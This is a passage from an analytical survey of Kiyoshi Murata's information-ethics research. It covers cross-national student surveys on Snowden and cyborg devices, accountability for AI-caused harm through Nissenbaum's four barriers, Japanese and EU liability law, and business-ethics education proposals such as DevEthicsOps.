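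Lack of knowledge probably explains part of Snowden's low score among Japanese students. More than half had not heard of the revelations before the survey, and Adams and colleagues counted "no opinion" as zero, which would have pulled the average towards the middle. But students in Mexico and Taiwan knew about as little and still gave clearly higher scores, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

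The results do not fit a simple contrast between Japan and the West. German and Japanese students gave privacy almost the same average importance, although Germany has a reputation for guarding it closely. Students in Japan, China and Taiwan all worried less about government than about companies, but Taiwanese students were more than three times as likely as Japanese students to say they would follow Snowden's example. The 2009 paper does get some support from the Japanese students' explanations of why privacy mattered, which mostly described concrete damage, including damage to family, friends and colleagues.

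The samples are enough to show that Japanese students differed from the others, since the gaps are wide and the Japanese group is large. (The comparison gives its size as 1,581 in one place and 1,851 in another, apparently a misprint.) But the results cannot be extended to the eight populations as a whole, because only students took part, and in Japan 65 academics encouraged their own students to respond. Students in Spain, Mexico and Sweden answered in English, which may have favoured those with more international interests. The New Zealand and German groups are too small for fine comparisons. Adams, Hosell and Murata (2017) report in *Following Snowden, German uncertainty about monitoring* that young Germans would be more willing to follow Snowden at home than in America, but the international comparison found that difference statistically significant only in Sweden and China.

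The Japanese sample is also large enough to make very small differences statistically significant. Japanese students who had heard of Snowden were more worried about the police and secret services than those who had not, but only by about 0.13 to 0.14 points. Adams and colleagues suggest that students who already worried about surveillance paid more attention to the news.

An outside poll supports the generally favourable view of Snowden. The ACLU's *Snowden Poll Results*, from an online survey of adults in ten countries, found that most people aged 18 to 34 who knew of him had a positive opinion, with the highest figures in continental Europe. Answers about what people would do in Snowden's place are less reliable, because very few will ever have to choose and the Chinese students had an obvious reason to be careful even in a questionnaire.

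### Willingness to use cyborg devices

In the cyborg studies, respondents considered another choice that few of them had faced, whether to use such devices to improve on their natural abilities. In *Cross-cultural study about cyborg market acceptance*, Murata, Arias-Oliva and Pelegrín-Borondo (2019) assumed that companies selling the devices would have to take culture into account. They surveyed 586 students, split almost evenly between Japan and Spain, and found no significant difference in acceptance between the two countries. Of the three possible influences they tested on the intention to use the devices, ethical judgement was the strongest.

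This result counts against the view that culture decides the matter. With nearly 300 students sampled in each country, the study would probably have detected a large difference, but it could have missed a small one. The result also doesn't establish that the Japanese and the Spanish in general agree, because students of similar age and education may have more in common with one another than with their grandparents.

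In 2020, Pelegrín-Borondo, Arias-Oliva, Murata and Mar Souto-Romero published a larger study of 1,563 students in seven countries, *Does Ethical Judgment Determine the Decision to Become a Cyborg?* They used a standard questionnaire that divides ethical judgement into several parts, including egoism (whether an act serves the person's own interests) and contractualism (whether it breaks an unspoken promise or duty). Together the parts accounted for 48% of the variation in students' intention to use the devices. Egoism had the most influence and contractualism the least.

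Nearly half is a high figure for a survey of this kind, but the word "ethical" makes it sound more surprising than it is. If the most important part of the judgement is whether an implant would be good for oneself, the study has partly found that people want things they expect to benefit from. It also cannot show whether the judgement or the desire came first, since a student who already likes the idea of a better memory may decide afterwards that there is nothing wrong with it. The respondents were students judging products that most of them had never seen, so the figure is weak evidence of what older people would accept or what anyone would buy.

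### Brain-machine interfaces and disability

At ETHICOMP in 2024, according to Meiji University, Orito, Murata and five colleagues presented a paper on whether brain-machine interfaces are useful to people with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles. These interfaces turn signals from the brain into commands for a computer or other machine, and some can also send signals back to the brain.

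Orito, Murata and others then surveyed people with and without disabilities, and Orito presented the work in Lisbon in September 2025. According to ETHICOMP's *Program for Wednesday, September 17th* (2025), the survey compared how the two groups saw the usefulness, risks and ethical problems of the interfaces, including mental privacy, the protection of what a device might reveal about a person's thoughts. The programme does not include the number of respondents or the results.

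The design is still better than surveying students alone. Someone who cannot speak or use a keyboard may accept a risk to mental privacy that a healthy student would refuse. A survey of both groups can show whether they differ in this way, but it cannot easily show that disability is the reason, because the groups may also differ in age, health and experience with assistive technology. "People with disabilities" is also a broad category. It includes people who might regain the ability to communicate through an interface and others who would have no use for one, so an average could hide the views of those with the most at stake.

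## Who answers for harm done by AI systems

Murata thinks that people harmed by AI systems often cannot name anyone responsible, because the systems learn their behaviour from data and even their engineers cannot fully predict or control it. Someone hurt by a faulty implant, by contrast, can usually name its maker. Yamazaki, Murata and colleagues made this argument about AI at ETHICOMP in *Post-Truth Society* (2020), and Murata has returned to it several times since.

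### The post-truth society

Murata uses "post-truth society" to mean one where AI systems shape what people can know, truth loses its value and no one answers for harm. Yamazaki and colleagues first discuss the search results, posts and advertisements that companies select for each user by analysing large databases. They call this selection "pseudo-personalised" because it steers people in a direction that suits the company. The more people depend on it, the more it determines what they can find out about the world. False information about a person can also stay online for years, and others take it for fact. Deepfakes are an extreme case. These doctored videos can make someone appear to say or do anything, and their victims have great difficulty finding anyone to hold responsible.

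The loss of truth and the loss of accountability are separate problems, though. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, everyone may agree on what happened and still disagree about who must answer for it. Truth can also be lost without much help from AI. Yamazaki and colleagues compare the post-truth society they describe to the COVID-19 pandemic, when some experts gave wrong information and nobody took responsibility for it, but those were human failures. Their argument about accountability is stronger, and it holds even if their fears about truth are exaggerated.

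### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which make it hard to find the person or organisation that must explain a harm and answer for it. Yamazaki and colleagues think AI has made all four worse.

Nissenbaum called the first "many hands". Designers, programmers, managers and salespeople all contribute to a system, so no one person is clearly to blame when it fails. Open-source software, which anyone may use and change, adds more contributors. Programmers build systems out of reusable modules, and many AI systems contain Hadoop or Spark, two open-source programs for processing large amounts of data. A company can therefore depend on people whose names it does not know.

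Bugs, or software errors, are a barrier because people accept them as inevitable, and it seems unfair to blame a programmer for something nobody could avoid. Open-source code was supposed to have fewer bugs because, with enough readers, someone would notice any mistake. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, and it became clear that few people had been reading the code. Hidden errors in a module also spread to any software that reuses it.

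The third barrier is the habit of blaming the computer. Makers have a more believable excuse when a system acts on its own and surprises them, especially when it works with other AI systems. Nissenbaum's last barrier, "ownership without liability", is the software industry's practice of claiming full property rights in its products while refusing responsibility for what they do. Open-source providers usually refuse responsibility too, and online services make users accept the risk before they can use them.

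Machine learning seems to make the third barrier worse, but the case against open-source code is less convincing. Reused code contributed to deaths long before modern AI. Yamazaki and colleagues themselves mention the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that ran partly on software from an earlier model and gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Open-source projects usually keep a public record of who changed what, and the programmer responsible for the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL admitted the mistake within days. OpenSSL mainly lacked money and people to check the code, which the large companies that relied on it could have provided.

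### The wrongly targeted advertisement

Yamazaki and colleagues apply the argument to four cases. In the first three, a driverless car kills a pedestrian, a robot guard kills a burglar and a robot soldier kills an enemy. These machines also reduce road deaths, make buildings more secure and reduce war deaths, respectively. In the fourth case, an AI system sends someone an irrelevant advertisement.

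A mistargeted advertisement may mean that the system has built a false profile of the person who sees it. Suppose someone looks up debt advice for a friend and then starts to see advertisements for high-interest loans. The advertisements do little harm, but the profile behind them now wrongly describes the person as short of money. If a lender later buys that profile, the person may be unable to borrow and never learn why. The website that recorded the search, the firm that drew the conclusion, the people who wrote the software and the lender can each blame the others.

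An irrelevant advertisement is weak evidence of a false profile, since some advertisers show their ads to everyone. A false profile also does serious damage only if someone uses it for a more important decision than which advertisement to show. This is still the most useful of the four cases, because people don't complain about a profile they have never seen, so the harm may not be investigated as a death would be.

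Murata has also written about hidden harm of this kind in "Twenty Eighty-Four: From an Orwellian to a Kafkaesque Dystopia", a chapter for a handbook co-edited by Rogerson. In George Orwell's novel the citizens know that the state watches them, while in Franz Kafka's *The Trial* a man never learns what he is accused of. In an acrostic on the chapter, in the leave report published by Meiji University, Murata warns that people may lose their autonomy and rights without knowing it, even without open surveillance. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove used the same contrast in 2001 to describe commercial databases. Murata listed the chapter as forthcoming in 2024, but it had probably not come out by March 2026, when researchmap had no entry for it among Murata's recent publications.

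### A wider definition of a bug

Yamazaki and colleagues propose a wider definition of a bug. Under their definition, a system has a bug if it behaves in a way that its developers did not intend or expect and that behaviour harms people, society or the environment, even if the program contains no logical or coding error. The definition is meant to prevent developers from responding to harm by saying that the code worked exactly as written.

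If engineers cannot find such a bug, or removing it would cost too much, the only possible repair is to switch the system off. Yamazaki and colleagues accept that this seems to destroy the system's value, but they think running it regardless of the harm would destroy more, because the public would lose interest in AI.

The definition rightly directs attention to what a system does to people. But Nissenbaum counted bugs as a barrier because people excuse them, and if more failures count as bugs, people may excuse more failures. The definition also leaves out harm that a company expects, such as the effects of an app designed to keep children scrolling. Nor does it help with the driverless car, because the pedestrian's death would presumably count as a bug, yet more people would die if all such cars were switched off and they are safer than human drivers.

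Companies also have options between a full repair and a full shutdown, such as switching off the part of a system that does the harm. In 2015 Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, a case Murata cited in 2022. Google's solution was crude, but it stopped the service from using the label at all and kept the rest running.

### Professionals, users or companies

Yamazaki and colleagues are less clear about who should take responsibility. They first write that "only those computing professionals" who work for service providers can fill the gap. They then assign responsibility to the organisations and individuals that develop and use AI, and add that people outside these organisations can only react once a problem exists. They conclude that "everyone has to take his/her respective responsibility in computing", including end-users.

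These statements are easier to reconcile if preventing harm and answering for it are different tasks. Engineers are in the best position to prevent harm because they see a system before the public does. But most work for companies that make it hard for them to act as independent professionals, so Yamazaki and colleagues want more people to share the duty.

Murata's work uses "end-users" for two groups. The earlier *ICT Workers and Professional Attitudes* applies the word to employees who use information systems without being ICT professionals and who have power over the public. For example, a bank clerk can turn down a customer because of a computer-generated score, while the customer has no such power. The 2020 paper also uses "end-users" for people who click "agree" on a website, and criticizes companies for pushing responsibility onto them. Telling everyone to take responsibility could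 do the same, and it would add many more people to the "many hands" problem, Nissenbaum's first barrier.

As a practical measure, Yamazaki and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a non-profit body independent of companies and government design courses and license people at several levels. They proposed the licence merely as encouragement, though it would matter only if employers or the law required it.

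Murata's sole-authored 2022 chapter on the post-truth society gives a clearer answer. Murata places the duty on the organisations that dominate AI and argues that society must require them to deal with ethical and social problems before harm occurs. This is closer to Murata's general view that a company's responsibility should be as wide as its power. The 2020 paper had dismissed giving AI systems legal personality, which would let a court hold the system itself responsible. In 2022, Murata added that society might need to set conditions for such legal personality in the very distant future.

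Murata (2023), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, took a business perspective and again began with how hard it is to establish cause and responsibility when a system acts autonomously. His more recent work listed on researchmap includes a chapter in *AI and New Forms of Exclusion* (July 2025) and a book from the Tokyo publisher Chuokeizai-sha (November 2025).

### What the law already assigns

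Japanese law has some rules that apply to harm done by AI, although the 2020 paper is subtitled "The AI-driven society where no one is responsible". In April 2026, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explained how existing rules apply to AI in its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*. The guidance does not bind the courts, but it draws on earlier rulings and expert discussion.

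Under Japan's negligence rules, people are liable if they could have foreseen the damage and failed in a duty to avoid it. METI applies this differently depending on whether a person makes the final decision. If an AI system only assists, as when a lawyer uses one for research, the user owes the same care as without it, and following the system's advice does not, in principle, lower that standard. The developer is rarely liable to third parties, provided that it has explained the system's limits and taken any design precautions the risk required. METI cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a car navigation system down a narrow, overgrown road, scratched the car, and unsuccessfully sued the manufacturers.

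Cases in which AI replaces human judgement are harder. For these, METI draws on two Supreme Court rulings on cash machines. When a thief withdraws money with someone else's card, no bank employee has made a decision that a court could assess, so the court asks whether the bank took enough care in setting up and running the whole system. In the same way, a company that lets AI decide has to choose a system good enough for the task, build a safe process around it and check that its accuracy does not decline. METI usually considers a system good enough if it performs as well as a reasonable person doing the same job.

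The law also has an answer to the problem of many hands. If several parties commit wrongs that together cause the damage, each is liable for all of it, and the victim does not have to work out their shares.

A victim still has to show that somebody was careless, and may get nothing if every company involved took reasonable care. Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but in Japan it covers only physical goods. It can apply to a robot that contains AI, but not to an AI service on a website. METI's experts did not discuss open-source AI, or cases where the developer, the provider and the business user are three separate companies. Yamazaki and colleagues had worried about such long chains of contributors.

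The European Union has gone further by revising its Product Liability Directive to count software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the defects. Courts may also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect too hard for the victim to prove. These rules deal with Nissenbaum's first and fourth barriers far more directly than a licence for users would.

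Neither system does much about the advertisement. The EU directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not false profiles, so the person would have to discover the profile and then turn to data protection law. Liability also differs from accountability, because an insured company can pay compensation without explaining what went wrong.

### The 2023 survey of business ethics

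Murata and colleagues have since studied what people inside companies think ethics is for. The Universidade Autónoma de Lisboa credits their 2025 Lisbon paper, "Information Ethics Education for Business People", to Murata, Orito, Adams, Yasunori Fukuta and Tatsuya Yamazaki. The paper uses their 2023 online survey in Japan of certified professional engineers working for companies, full-time employees with no professional qualification, and third- and fourth-year business students.

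According to the abstract in the ETHICOMP programme, the engineers knew more than the other two groups about most ethical initiatives in business. Murata and co-authors think much of this knowledge comes from the courses, some of them on engineering ethics, that professional engineers must take to maintain and improve their skills. The employees understood compliance about as well as the students but knew less about corporate social responsibility and the environmental goals that companies now advertise. They also considered all of these initiatives less important than the other groups did, and did not see ethical problems at work as their own concern. In every group, most people had never heard the standard terms for studying the ethical and social effects of new technology.

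Most respondents in all three groups thought that a company should act on ethics as long as this did not harm its long-term profits. Employees and students tended to put short-term profit ahead of ethics, but most engineers did not.

The abstract gives no sample sizes or percentages, so even the statistically significant differences could be small. Knowing the vocabulary of business ethics also doesn't mean that someone behaves well. Japan's professional engineer qualification covers many fields, including construction, so some of the engineers may never have worked on an information system. Kanematsu (2024) studied a more relevant group in *Report on Survey of Professionalism and Ethics Among Japanese IT Professionals*. More than 60% of the respondents followed a code of ethics, which in many cases they or their employer had written.

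Other evidence supports the finding about ordinary employees. The London-based Institute of Business Ethics found that, among employees in 16 countries, those in Japan were the least likely to know that their organisation had written ethical standards and the least likely to report misconduct. They were also among the most likely to feel pressure to break the rules, often because of a boss's orders or an unrealistic deadline. Employees can learn about the standards in a course, but a course will not make their deadlines more realistic.

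### Ethics for profit and vocational ethics

Murata and co-authors take the answers about profit as a warning. They argue that if a company behaves well because good behaviour is profitable, its ethics is only a means to profit and no longer deserves to be called ethics. Such a company has little reason to look for problems that nobody has noticed yet.

The second point is stronger. A company's motives matter a great deal when the harm is invisible, even if the people it protects may not care about them. An inaccurate advertising profile causes no scandal or lawsuit, so a company that cares only about its reputation will not correct it. However, the survey supports the argument less than it seems to. Someone who says that ethics should not ruin a company's long-term finances may value ethics for its own sake and also want the company to survive.

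In a 2019 chapter on traditional vocational ethics, Murata looked to the Tokugawa era (1603–1868) for a better reason than profit to guide companies. The Japanese developed ethical ideas about work in that period, some of them from Buddhism, in which people owe their lives to others and should repay the debt. Murata argued that Japan lost sight of these values as it became a capitalist democracy, and has dealt poorly with the ethics of ICT as a result. He concluded that the Japanese should restore the values while recognising their limits.

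The idea of a debt to others gives an engineer a reason to care about strangers. But it is very hard to show that a whole society's values have declined, and companies in countries with no Tokugawa past have much the same problems with ICT. Murata also notes that masters often used samurai ideals of honour to secure their followers' loyalty. That kind of loyalty would make it harder for an engineer to tell an employer that a product is dangerous.

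### Teaching, a chief ethics officer and DevEthicsOps

In their 2025 paper, Murata and his co-authors recommend that companies teach information ethics to ordinary employees, who can now do a good deal of computing themselves with easy-to-use AI tools. They suggest discussing cases with a good mentor and updating the lessons regularly. Professional engineers would help spread an ethical attitude among their colleagues. The courses may include ethical principles, but the authors compare these to perfume, which people should smell and not swallow. They want employees to think for themselves, and they reject all indoctrination.

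Companies would also appoint a chief ethics officer to look after the ethical culture and the courses. For the systems themselves, Murata and co-authors propose "DevEthicsOps". It builds on DevOps, a common way of organising software work in which the people who develop a system work closely with those who run it, and would make ethical practice part of both jobs. The authors think the better-known approach, "ethics by design", can leave the impression that the ethical work is finished once the design is.

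This suits AI well, because after a system is released it can learn from new data and people can find new uses for it. It also fits the wider definition of a bug, since unexpected harm usually appears only when a system is in use. But the proposal is still an outline, and it leaves open who decides that a system is doing too much harm. It also leaves open whether the chief ethics officer could stop a profitable product against the sales department's wishes or would mostly organise courses.

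METI's guidance gives companies a legal reason to do some of this, because a company that lets AI make decisions may be negligent if it fails to monitor the results. Murata would not call it ethics if a company adopted DevEthicsOps to avoid being sued, since it would be protecting its profits, but the company might still find the faults in its systems sooner.
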